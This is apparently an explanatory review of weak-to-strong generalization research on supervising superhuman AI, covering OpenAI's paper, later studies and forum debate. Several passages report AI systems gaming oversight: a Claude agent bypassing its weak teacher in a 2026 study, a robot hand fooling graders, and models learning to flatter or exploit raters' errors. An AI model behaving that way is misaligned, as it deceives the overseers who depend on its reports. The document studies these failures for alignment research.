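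The paper's method is a bad fit for philosophical questions. The researchers could calculate PGR on science questions because they had the correct answers. Nobody has an agreed list of correct answers about how to weigh one person's values against another's, so researchers couldn't measure a strong ceiling to compare a student with. The commenter's worry is therefore serious for the later stages of the plan, but it applies much less to tasks like finding security holes, where people can eventually discover whether the model was right.

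"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" does not treat its assumptions as necessarily valid by default. It says researchers should test them, try to make them true or prepare for the possibility that they are false.

### The differences the authors conceded

Burns and colleagues listed two main ways their experiment differs from people supervising superhuman AI. OpenAI's blog post gives only the first as an example.

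One difference is that a superhuman model may find human errors easier to imitate than the paper's student models found the small models' errors. Future models will probably learn from a great deal of human writing, as current ones do, and become very good at predicting what people will say. When developers finetune such a model on human labels, it may most easily learn how a person would label each example. The students in the paper had no comparable training in predicting the small models' answers. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for concern, since in its analysis the student's performance approaches the supervisor's in the limit unless something constrains the training.

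This difference may shrink as AI-generated text spreads, because pretrained models will have seen more of what weaker models write. According to the November 2025 essay, GPT-4 could easily have learned to mimic the finetuned supervisor if its pretraining data had included large amounts of the supervisor's text.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ, in some form. A superhuman model's pretraining data may contain no such examples of its most important abilities, because no person has ever displayed those abilities in writing. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't emerge without pretraining. That fits both the worry about leakage and Burns and colleagues' more hopeful idea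 that pretraining gives a model useful concepts which weak labels can then bring out.

The November 2025 essay takes the leakage argument further. If the method works by steering a model towards good behaviour it has already seen, the best it can achieve is roughly the best human performance in the pretraining data. To exceed that, the model would have to rely on other tendencies, such as those built into its architecture, which needn't resemble the ways people extend ideas. The essay's author didn't rule this out, since chatbots already give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before. But results from human-level tasks would then be weak evidence about superhuman ones, because the model would be relying on a different mechanism.

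Both of these differences make the experiment look more promising than the real problem. The supervisor also always judged familiar kinds of examples, from the same dataset it had trained on, a difference that the authors didn't list but that has the same effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) observes that people may have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as complex, which would make their supervision weaker still. It proposes using several weak supervisors and having the student learn how much weight to give each.

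In another respect the experiment may be too pessimistic. A GPT-2-level supervisor can only label, while people can also explain what they meant, decline to answer, write down general principles or ask another AI for help. The commenter's objection was about labels, but it drew attention to how much of this the experiment leaves out. The small model is a reasonable substitute if human supervision will consist mostly of choosing the better of two replies, but a poor one if people will rely on all these other methods.

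### The case for an imperfect analogy

Burns and colleagues said that their setup removed one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the future problem of supervising superhuman AI, and that they didn't consider the setup final.

Much of their case was practical. Researchers can use any pair of models and almost any task, without needing the most expensive systems. They also don't have to recruit people, so they can test ideas quickly. Success could be useful straight away, too. If GPT-3-level supervision were enough to make GPT-4 follow instructions well, developers could align current models much more cheaply.

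"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also argues that researchers can't wait for the real problem to appear and then learn from their mistakes, because a single failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic. They have to work with substitutes. Appendix F advises them to list the ways in which the substitute differs from the real thing, vary the setup to see which results change, and revise it as they learn what advanced models are like. The paper warns against judging a method only by its usefulness today, which it describes as a common failing of experimental alignment research.

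This is a good defence of running the experiments, and it doesn't depend on the analogy being close. A method's failure even under these favourable conditions is a useful warning, while success is weaker evidence because the conceded differences could be responsible for it. The commenter's objection to the reward-model result is harder to answer this way, because a better substitute for human errors would not show whether people should be labelling those examples at all.

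"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggested a fairly direct way to check whether the small model is a fair stand-in for people. Researchers could replace it with people who know much less than the student model, such as eight-year-olds, and see whether GPT-4 generalized from their labels in a similar way. OpenAI's researchers left that experiment to future work. Anthropic's 2026 study again used a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, in place of the human supervisor.

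## Did the strong model already know the answers from its pretraining?

The commenter who suspected pretraining leakage in the second LessWrong thread was reacting to the paper's curves showing how well the large models do from a prompt alone, with no finetuning on the task. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while the few-shot prompt here adds five examples with answers. The commenter knew that Burns and colleagues had raised the leakage problem themselves, but argued that if five examples recover most of the gap, the student doesn't need finetuning and the weak supervisor "is just eliciting the knowledge that's already there".

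This combines the claim that the student already had the ability with the claim that it got the ability from human-level examples of the task. The paper's experiments test the first claim much better than the second.

### Five examples in a prompt

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their 22 language tasks, including SciQ and three of the ETHICS datasets. They gave the model very short instructions. For SciQ, they told it to expect a science question and an answer, and to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

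Prompting worked badly at most model sizes but much better for the largest models, where on many of the tasks five correctly labelled examples were competitive with full finetuning on correct labels. The paper shows this only as curves and gives no PGR for prompting. The commenter guessed that five examples recover the majority of the gap, with a question mark after "majority", and this was a reasonable guess for the largest models.

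Those five labels were correct, however, and accuracy fell when the weak supervisor supplied them instead. Prompting the largest students with five weak labels still worked about as well as plain finetuning on weak labels, or better. Finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss generally beat both.

Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, which is too little for a model to learn much science from. The largest students must have gained nearly all of their ability in pretraining, and Burns and colleagues agree that eliciting it was "relatively straightforward".

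Leaked examples in the pretraining data don't explain the smaller students' results as easily. Every model in the series was pretrained on the same dataset, so the smaller models saw any leaked examples too. Most of these smaller models did poorly when prompted, but they still usually outperformed their supervisors after finetuning on weak labels. If they had learned something useful from leaked examples, prompting wasn't enough to bring it out.

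Burns and colleagues also conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, since a prompt may work especially well when the model has seen similar text before. If they are right, the commenter was judging the main results by the prompting curves, which leakage inflates most. The 2024 version of the paper still lists this conjecture as something to test.

Chess is a useful comparison because the paper describes the pretraining data, which included games by players rated 1800 or higher, written in the same notation as the puzzles. The students had therefore seen strong human play, though not always the best moves, which the puzzles require. With the smallest supervisors, students still recovered almost none of the gap, and some ended up worse than the same models without finetuning. Leakage alone therefore doesn't make weak labels work, and bad enough labels can even suppress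 an ability the model already has.

### Looking inside the network

A model can also fail a prompt because it misunderstands the request. Linear probes avoid this problem by reading the network's internal activity. On the large model before finetuning, probes reached 72% accuracy, which is 22 points above guessing, compared with 32 points for full finetuning. The researchers probed only the final layer, so this figure may understate what the network contained.

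In a more direct test in the paper's appendix, the researchers froze both the small and the large model and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. They trained the large model's classifier on the small model's labels. The results looked much like those from full finetuning. A frozen network can't learn anything new, so the large model's advantage had to come from distinctions it could already make.

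*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* applied a similar test to copies of two language models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. It froze each copy and trained a classifier on a smaller model's judgements of which replies were more helpful or harmless. The first 15 or so Pythia copies did no better than the smaller model. Results improved with later copies, then levelled off. In one case, how well a probe could read the task from a copy accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong results.

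All of this supports the commenter's first claim but provides little evidence about the second. A later copy has been trained on more text of every kind, including more examples of the task. A probe can show that a network distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but it can't show how the network learned to do so.

The word "just" in the comment may also be too strong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and finish at 75%, and attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. It investigates this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the OpenAI paper's language tasks. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which the student has difficult general skills from pretraining and learns an easier, specialised one from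 the supervisor. On this account, training on the labels teaches the student something new as well as eliciting what it already knows.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with public models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that weren't too easy to be informative. The group then tried several ways to improve the student further, but none helped consistently. They suggested that plain finetuning may already elicit nearly everything the student "knows" about these tasks. If so, some of the remaining gap between the student and the strong ceiling may come from what the ceiling model learned from its correct labels, rather than from knowledge the student failed to use.

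### Reading the material without the answers

One of the reward-model experiments comes closer to testing leakage, because the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations and replies, without people's preferences. They reasoned that a task is easier to elicit when the model already represents it prominently. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that a model trained to predict online reviews learned to represent whether a review was positive or negative.

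The extra training raised PGR. It also helped models that learned from correct labels, so the researchers gave the strong ceiling the same training before calculating PGR. The student therefore closed a larger share of the gap even though the ceiling was higher. PGR improved when they gave the weak supervisors the extra training as well.

So exposure to the right kind of text makes weak labels more effective. The student saw bad replies as well as good ones, so it couldn't simply have copied approved answers. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this might be a similar kind of leakage. They suggested that future work repeat the test with replies written only by weaker models. Without that test, we can't tell whether the improvement came from familiarity with the subject or from examples of good work.

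### Image models that never saw a label

The paper's best evidence against leakage comes from its experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so that training included no image categories for this task or any other.

AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories. The researchers froze the DINO networks, trained a linear classifier on top of each using AlexNet's labels, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000 images.

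| Student network | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, though neither had seen a correct label at any stage. According to the 2024 version of the paper, there is "guaranteed to be no pretraining leakage" here. That is right if leakage means seeing people do the task, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't always require such leakage.

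The result is less reassuring about superhuman skills. Recognising what is in a photograph is an ordinary human ability, and the differences between a dog and a boat are visible in the pictures, so a network can learn to separate them before anyone gives it labels. A subtle security flaw may not stand out from working code in the same way. The experiment was also small, with one supervisor and two students, and the better student recovered a smaller share of its gap.

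### When eliciting knowledge is the aim

Burns and colleagues could accept most of the LessWrong comment without giving up their project, because they aimed to elicit what the student already knows. On this view, the student is supposed to know the answers already, and the method works if people's flawed labels are enough to bring that knowledge out.

People still disagree about whether knowledge that nobody has ever displayed is as easy to elicit as knowledge that people have. A superhuman model might pick up an ability by finding patterns across a lot of text, or through reinforcement learning, without seeing a person use it. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls such knowledge latent and suggests it might be harder to elicit.

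Some theoretical work supports their view. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a simplified two-layer network that has learned several skills in pretraining, and prove that training it on a weak specialist's outputs can bring out the relevant skill without losing the others. But their proof assumes that the network already represents these skills, so it doesn't show whether pretraining would produce a usable representation of something no person can do.

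Guessing a blogger's gender from their writing is a rare example of a skill at which pretrained models are already far better than people, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Few people write out such guesses, so the models presumably learned the skill from patterns in the text. Neither prompting with weak human labels nor the training that companies give their commercial models drew out the full ability. This supports the worry about latent knowledge, though it doesn't test finetuning on weak labels, the weak-to-strong paper's main method.

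The same study shows why a developer may need labels even when the model has the knowledge. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and, using a method that needs no labels, asked a model to pick the better of two poems. The model did no better than chance because nothing in the setup specified that "better" meant mentioning the sun. Weak labels could have supplied that information.

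On other tasks the supervisor adds very little. In Anthropic's 2026 study, one of the Claude agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but it illustrates the commenter's point, because a high PGR can reflect what the student could have done without the supervisor.

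Eliciting whatever the model represents most prominently is also risky, because that may not be the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that all the prompting and probing methods it studied did worse on data in which some feature other than truth stood out. It concluded that earlier tests on cleaner datasets may have been too optimistic. These methods use either no labels or labels only for easy examples, so the result doesn't directly apply to weak labels, but it does suggest that a model can know the truth and still give people something else.

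### Is the best of the pretraining data a ceiling?

The November 2025 essay argues that if weak labels only steer the student towards good behaviour it saw in pretraining, the student can do roughly as well as the best of its pretraining data, but no better. The essay adds that such a student can handle kinds of cases its supervisor didn't cover, but only if the pretraining data did.

The essay's warning about pretraining data written by weak models follows from the same supposition. If the strong model is trained on such data, the closest match to the labels may be the weak model itself. The essay includes no experiment on this, and its author says how quickly the method breaks down is an empirical question.

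The ceiling is probably not strict, judging by the blogger example and by chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on human games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. Models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when they almost always chose their most probable move. A player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% against the weaker player. The researchers explain the improvement as a kind of majority vote. Players make different mistakes, so choosing the most likely move avoids many of them.

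The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. The researchers link this to a lack of diversity in the games, since a majority vote corrects few mistakes when the voters make the same ones. The experiments also had no weak supervisor. They show that a model can outperform every person it learned from by cancelling out their errors, which is much less than discovering something none of them could have understood.

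Anything further would have to come from the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies. These can be enough in a toy problem. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with no pretraining learned from a weak model's labels. With 75 examples, it memorised the labels and did about as well as its supervisor on new cases. With enough examples it became almost perfect, although its accuracy fell again if training continued. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges several such theoretical results, but argues that pretraining is what makes the effect reliable in real language models.

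The essay calls these biases "alien". In a toy problem, researchers can choose a correct answer that fits the network's biases. The difficulty is that nobody has made a transformer's biases match what people would want in situations they don't understand.

### Hiding a skill from pretraining

Researchers could test the commenter's second claim by removing a skill from the pretraining data and then measuring weak-to-strong generalization on that skill. A search found no experiment from 2024 to 2026 that did both. The closest is the comparison of saved copies of Pythia and OLMo, which varies the amount of the student's pretraining but not the content of the data.

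The first half, removing a subject from the pretraining data, is feasible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes doing this with medical content. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering was equivalent to multiplying the computing power needed for medical ability by about 7,000, and it worked better on larger models.

The researchers would have to remove examples of people exercising the skill from the pretraining data but keep the facts from which a model could work it out. For medicine, that might mean removing diagnoses of individual patients but keeping the physiology textbooks. Removing the whole subject would be too crude, because the student would have no medical knowledge to elicit and its strong ceiling would fall too. The researchers could then train one large model on the filtered data and another on the full data, give both the same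 weak labels, and see how much of the gap each one closed.

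## Will a strong student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Yudkowsky called the paper's main result obvious and explained why in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted in his roundup. Yudkowsky imagined a supervisor whose labels are the correct answers plus random noise. The student learns how probable each label is, and the researchers count its most probable label as its answer. "In that exact setup", he said, the student would obviously outperform its supervisor and might even be perfect.

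According to OpenAI's blog post, one might naively expect the student to imitate all of its supervisor's errors instead. The right expectation depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a supervisor labels ten types of yes-or-no question, and its labels are right 70% of the time. All the questions of a given type have the same correct answer.

If the mistakes are random, about 70% of the labels for each type will be right, so a student that learns the most common label for each type will score 100%.

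The supervisor could instead always be right about seven types and wrong about the other three. The labels are still 70% right, but a student that learns the most common answer for each type scores 70%, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is zero.

The student can even do worse than its supervisor. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on six types and 40% of the time on the other four, its labels are again 70% right overall. The student gets the six types right and the four types wrong, so it scores 60%.

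Commenters in a later LessWrong thread discussed an image-classification experiment with a similar threshold. Networks could learn from mostly wrong labels as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any particular wrong one. One commenter read the results as showing close to 90% accuracy when the correct label was slightly more common, but only about 50% when a wrong label was equally common.

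Yudkowsky thinks human mistakes are systematic rather than random. In his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a model that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn these errors too. He could therefore find OpenAI's result obvious and still not be reassured about human supervision.

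A small model's mistakes aren't strictly random either. Given the same question, it computes the same probabilities every time, so its mistakes depend on the question. They only look random to a student that can't predict them, and a more capable student might predict them. Burns and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must consider a supervisor's errors in relation to the particular student. They conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor's labels will generalize worse, at least with plain finetuning.

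### How often students agreed with wrong labels

Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors on test questions. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer at least 20% of the time. The researchers found signs of this imitation on language tasks, chess and reward models, and at all model sizes.

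In the same LessWrong thread, people argued about how much this copying had reduced the students' accuracy. One commenter estimated from the paper's graphs that, on a language task, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and the student agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and about 70% of its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no task, this means the student got 28% of the questions wrong by agreeing with a mistake (70% of 40%) and 6% wrong by rejecting a correct label (10% of 60%). The commenter concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

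Another commenter objected that two models can make the same mistake without one copying the other. Some questions are hard for both, so the student might have got them wrong even after training on correct labels. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, they make very similar predictions, and copying explains little of that. The graph doesn't show how the strong ceiling model did on the questions the supervisor got wrong, so readers can't tell which mistakes the student copied and which it would have made anyway.

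That objection is correct, but the paper's probe experiment still allows a rough limit. Large models finetuned on correct labels averaged 82% there on a subset of the language tasks. If the ceiling was similar here, the student would have got about 18% of the questions wrong even with correct labels. Training on weak labels would then account for at least 16 points of its 34% error rate. The estimate of 28 points is probably too high, but copying could still have caused around half of the errors.

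Shared mistakes are also a problem, since a student can't correct an error it would make on its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes weak-to-strong gains to differences in what the two models have learned, and reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This could limit a plan in which each AI supervises a slightly stronger one, because neighbouring models in the chain might make the same mistakes.

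The most encouraging finding is that larger students agreed with fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because they had trained all the students to imitate their supervisors, and the larger ones had more capacity to do it. They suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting another model's errors, at least with relatively little finetuning data. Earlier researchers had noticed something similar when they trained one model to reproduce another's predictions.

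However, a student can disagree with its supervisor and still be wrong. On chess, too, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but their PGR was lower. A chess position usually has many bad moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one.

### Copying more as training continues

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student with unlimited training data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Their students had limited data and saw it only a few times, so they could still outperform their supervisors.

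Even so, some students lost accuracy during training. Reward models only a little larger than their supervisors typically improved throughout, but the accuracy of much larger ones often rose at first, then began to fall well before they had seen every example once. These students were learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes from new examples, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises examples it has seen repeatedly.

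The researchers measured the loss by finding the point in training when each student did best on the correct answers. Stopping there raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward models. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched weak labels it hadn't trained on, which a developer could do without correct answers.

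With plain finetuning, reward models usually recovered about 10% of the gap, so stopping training at the best moment would have raised that to only about 15%. The drop in accuracy late in training explains little of their poor performance, though it explains more on the language tasks.

Students much larger than their supervisors overfitted more, even though larger students copied fewer mistakes. Both can be true because the overfitting result compares a student with itself earlier in training, while the agreement result compares students of different sizes. A very large student can lose some of its early accuracy and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a smaller student.

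The toy network in *From Linear to Nonlinear* , which lost accuracy if training continued, is a simpler case of the same pattern.

The OpenAI researchers tried several standard ways to prevent overfitting, as well as a training objective designed for noisy labels, but none produced a significant improvement, though they hadn't tuned each method carefully. The standard methods were penalising large weights (the numbers that training adjusts) more heavily, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and allowing finetuning to make only simple changes to each layer. Adding random errors to the weak labels made them harder to imitate, especially early in training, but the students ended up no better. On language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss worked better than these methods.

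### Making errors easy or impossible to copy

In Appendix E, Burns and colleagues varied the supervisor's errors. They used a medium-sized language model to turn each SciQ science question into a long list of numbers, or features. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of the features, from the first 10 up to the first 1,000. Its accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%, depending on how many it could use. The student was the same kind of classifier but could use all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly by ignoring the extra ones.

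These students did hardly any better than their supervisors. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with the correct answers and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

Finally, the researchers combined both kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels from the supervisor with 300 features, which was about 80% accurate. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random mistakes but keeping the systematic ones, as the example with ten question types would suggest.

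The researchers also finetuned language models on several sets of artificial labels that were all equally accurate but had errors in different places:

- on random questions
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions the strong ceiling model was least sure about
- on the questions the strong ceiling model was most confidently right about.

PGR varied greatly between these sets. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. Students trained by a real supervisor often generalized well for a while before they began copying its errors, while those trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training.

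In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's opinion, followed by "What do you think?" The student could then read the supervisor's label instead of having to predict it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the auxiliary confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

This task is artificial, since a student could match the labels without looking at the science question or other material it was supposed to judge. The 60-second summary also says the task seems somewhat toy-like, and its author was trying to improve on it. But the result is still a serious warning about the main results, because it suggests that students did well partly because their supervisors were hard to imitate. A model that has read a lot of human writing might be able to predict a person's opinion without being given a sentence that states it.

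The random labels have the opposite weakness. Burns and colleagues point out that it's trivial to choose errors that students will correct, and that such errors are very different from the ones people would make when supervising a superhuman model. The paper doesn't measure where human errors fall between these extremes.

### When copying a mistake causes other errors

According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), a student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

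Whether a strong student corrects its supervisor's mistakes depends on it treating similar questions alike. If a wrongly labelled question is surrounded by similar questions with correct labels, the student can copy the mistake only by getting some of the others wrong. It would then match fewer labels overall, so training favours correcting the mistake. If the supervisor is wrong about every question of that type, there are no correct labels nearby, and the student can copy the mistake and still match the labels.

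What counts as similar depends on the student. Suppose a supervisor answers every question about whales as if they were fish. A student that groups whales with dogs and horses, which the supervisor labels correctly, might get whales right too. But with enough wrong labels about whales, it could learn to treat them as an exception.

The November 2025 essay compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who only considers grammatical sentences can't reproduce most of the typos, so they learn almost as if someone had corrected the book. The comparison works because typos usually don't make sense, and it would be harder to learn from a textbook that was consistently wrong about whales in grammatical English.

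Lang and colleagues call the student's correction of wrong labels pseudolabel correction. They also study coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples the supervisor wasn't confident about, even if the student never trained on them. They show that researchers can test for the required conditions with limited data, and give evidence that the conditions hold in practice.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for predicting numerical values: the more the student disagrees with its supervisor, the more it improves on the supervisor. The result depends on assumptions about which rules the student can learn. Without them, a student could disagree by making new mistakes, as in chess.

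A student that can copy its supervisor won't necessarily do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves this in a simplified mathematical model. The supervisor is barely better than guessing, and the student could represent the supervisor's rule perfectly. The student even fits every label it trains on, including the wrong ones. But with enough labels, it becomes almost perfectly accurate on new examples, though it does no better than guessing if it has too few.

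This happens because the student's features make the true pattern more prominent than the supervisor's features do. Each label carries a faint trace of that pattern, and these traces add up over many labels. The mistakes are spread over a huge number of less important features, so they have little effect on any new example. The result is compatible with Burns and colleagues' argument about unlimited data, because Wu and Sahai's student always has more features than labels, however large the training set. It shows that more weak labels can sometimes make a capable student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

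*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a simpler way for a student to improve. A supervisor may have fitted its training data too closely, learning accidental details along with the real pattern. If the student's training penalises complicated rules more heavily than the supervisor's did, the student can avoid learning some of those details. It can also do better if the penalty happens to favour the correct kind of rule.

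*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows the limits of this sort of smoothing in linear regression. In its analysis, the student copies the supervisor's error directly on the concepts it learns, but inherits only a small fraction of the error in the parts of the problem it hardly learns. That helps if the supervisor's mistakes are mostly noise in minor details, but it doesn't protect the student from a mistaken concept.

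### Noise and bias

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about plain finetuning. They distinguish noisy supervisors, whose errors cancel out on average, from biased supervisors, whose errors point consistently in one direction. Noise means the student needs more labels to learn, but more labels don't remove a bias.

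For a biased supervisor, they prove a lower limit on the student's average squared error. Leaving out an extra term that is never negative, it is:

error ≥ (1 / (1 + η))² × W + (η / (1 + η))² × S

W is the supervisor's squared bias, S is the squared bias of the strong model before finetuning, and η measures how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. If η is zero, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias, and if η is very large, the student hardly changes and keeps its own bias. An intermediate η can reduce the error but not eliminate it. For example, if W and S are both 1, setting η to 1 still leaves an error of at least 0.5.

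The researchers illustrate the problem by teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. The supervisor, Falcon 7B, answered in the right style but made factual mistakes. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After finetuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". It said in pirate language that it would help, but it gave no rhymes. The original GPT-3.5 could easily list rhymes.

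Somerstep and colleagues got better results by asking the strong model to rewrite the labels before training. They put some of the weak answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and had it answer the remaining questions. It picked up the pirate style from the examples but correctly named Paul Newman. They then finetuned it on the new answers. They also tested the method on mathematical reasoning and on teaching a style of explanation, using GPT-4o-mini as well as GPT-3.5.

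Their theory is more pessimistic than Lang and colleagues', partly because it covers outputs that vary continuously. Such outputs don't form clearly separated groups of similar examples in which correct labels could outweigh mistakes. The yes-or-no tasks in the OpenAI paper are easier in this respect. But much of what people want from an AI assistant is open-ended writing, for which the pirate example may be a better guide. The rewriting method also assumes that the strong model already has the factual knowledge and only needs training on what kind of answer people want.

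### Learning what the grader approves

Mowshowitz thought a model could learn the general concept of truth from questions people can answer, but only if people were sure of the answers and nothing other than truth could explain why they had approved them. If even a little error got into the data, he expected the model to learn something like "what the grading system think is right when it sees it", which would closely resemble truth on familiar questions but differ from it on unfamiliar ones. He didn't expect such errors to correct themselves.

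He had the same worry about Leike's suggestion to train a model to generalize from people's judgements of debates between AIs. He thought a sufficiently capable model would learn to predict which arguments persuade human judges.

The 2023 results count against a strong version of this argument. The weak labels contained many errors, yet students usually answered more accurately than their supervisors. But the researchers tested the students on the same kinds of questions used in training, while Mowshowitz was most worried about unfamiliar ones.

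In a well-known experiment, researchers used people's judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to fool the graders by hovering between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. A commenter in the thread about Yudkowsky's list cited this example in the voice of a fictional pessimist. A fictional optimist replied that the robot had learned entirely by trial and error, while a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and changes only a little afterwards. The pessimist answered that pretraining on human text would make it easier for a model to predict and exploit raters' mistakes.

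Both arguments are plausible, and the experiments with small supervisors can't show which is right. The robot example shows why a small systematic error could matter more in practice than on a test. A reward model that is wrong about 1% of replies would score 99% on a test. But if a developer trains an assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, the assistant may learn to produce more and more of the kind the reward model gets wrong.

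### Should the student study its supervisor?

The commenter under Gao's announcement who wanted the student to run experiments on its supervisor was more hopeful about modelling the grader. This commenter, whom another reader calls Roger, wanted the student to separately predict the supervisor's label and the correct answer for each example. The student would also need a theory of the supervisor's mistakes, including systematic ones.

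Flattery was one of Roger's examples. A strong model might realise that people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, even though flattery doesn't make an answer better. It would then predict a higher label for a flattering answer, but not a higher true score. Roger thought the true score should be lower, since people dislike discovering that someone has manipulated them. If the model couldn't work this out from what it knew about people, it could ask them.

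The student would design its experiments to address the uncertainties that affected the most answers, then train on the supervisor's new labels. Machine learning developers already commonly do something similar: they collect extra labels for borderline cases because they learn more from those than from obvious ones.

The method could help with the imaginary supervisor that misclassifies whales. The student could ask it simpler questions, such as whether whales breathe air or feed their young milk. If the supervisor answers these correctly, the student has evidence that the supervisor's classification of whales is wrong, but if it gets these wrong too, more questions won't help. The student also needs some reason to think its second prediction is about the truth, because all its labels come from the supervisor. Roger relied on the student's existing knowledge for this.

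The reader who called the work a "good paper" liked the idea of experiments but worried about supervisors that make systematic mistakes. If only the student's built-in tendencies correct those mistakes, the student will do worse as it gets better at learning how the supervisor generalizes. This reader thought performance might go through an "uncanny valley", falling at first and recovering once the student learned how much the supervisor would want it to rely on its own judgement.

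The tests in Appendix E support the first half of this prediction. Students did little better than their supervisors when they could easily reproduce the supervisors' rules or read the labels in the prompt. The tests don't show the predicted recovery. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes, so a more capable student won't always be a better imitator.

### A much stronger student with unlimited labels

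The November 2025 essay argues that a strong student must eventually copy its supervisor's mistakes. Its author imagines a student that considers many possible explanations for its data and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. If one explanation is "this is exactly what the weak supervisor would say", the student should give it the most weight after seeing enough labels. The author adds that human students often learn to guess what their teacher wants to hear, even when they aren't much cleverer than the teacher.

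A student might still need to be far more capable than its supervisor to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The essay's author compares this imitation to faithfully emulating an old game console, which takes a far more powerful computer than the console itself. Across the very wide range of model sizes in the 2023 experiments, the largest students were the least likely to repeat mistakes on language tasks, and the paper didn't find a point where this trend reverses. The essay's author acknowledged not knowing the experimental results.

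The author also used coin flips to explain why a stronger student might fail to imitate its supervisor. Suppose the weak model assigns a 50% probability to a coin always landing heads and a 50% probability to it always landing tails. Sampling each label separately from this model gives a mixture of heads and tails. A student that can represent both kinds of trick coin but not a fair coin can't reproduce the mixture.

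In the comments, a reader objected that a supervisor with those beliefs would produce all heads or all tails, so it was unfair to expect the student to have the concept of a fair coin. The author agreed that the example was confusing and gave another, in which 90% of the weak model's outputs are well behaved and 10% are not. A very strong student should learn to misbehave 10% of the time. Weak-to-strong generalization happens when the student can't represent that mixture and settles on good behaviour as the closest fit.

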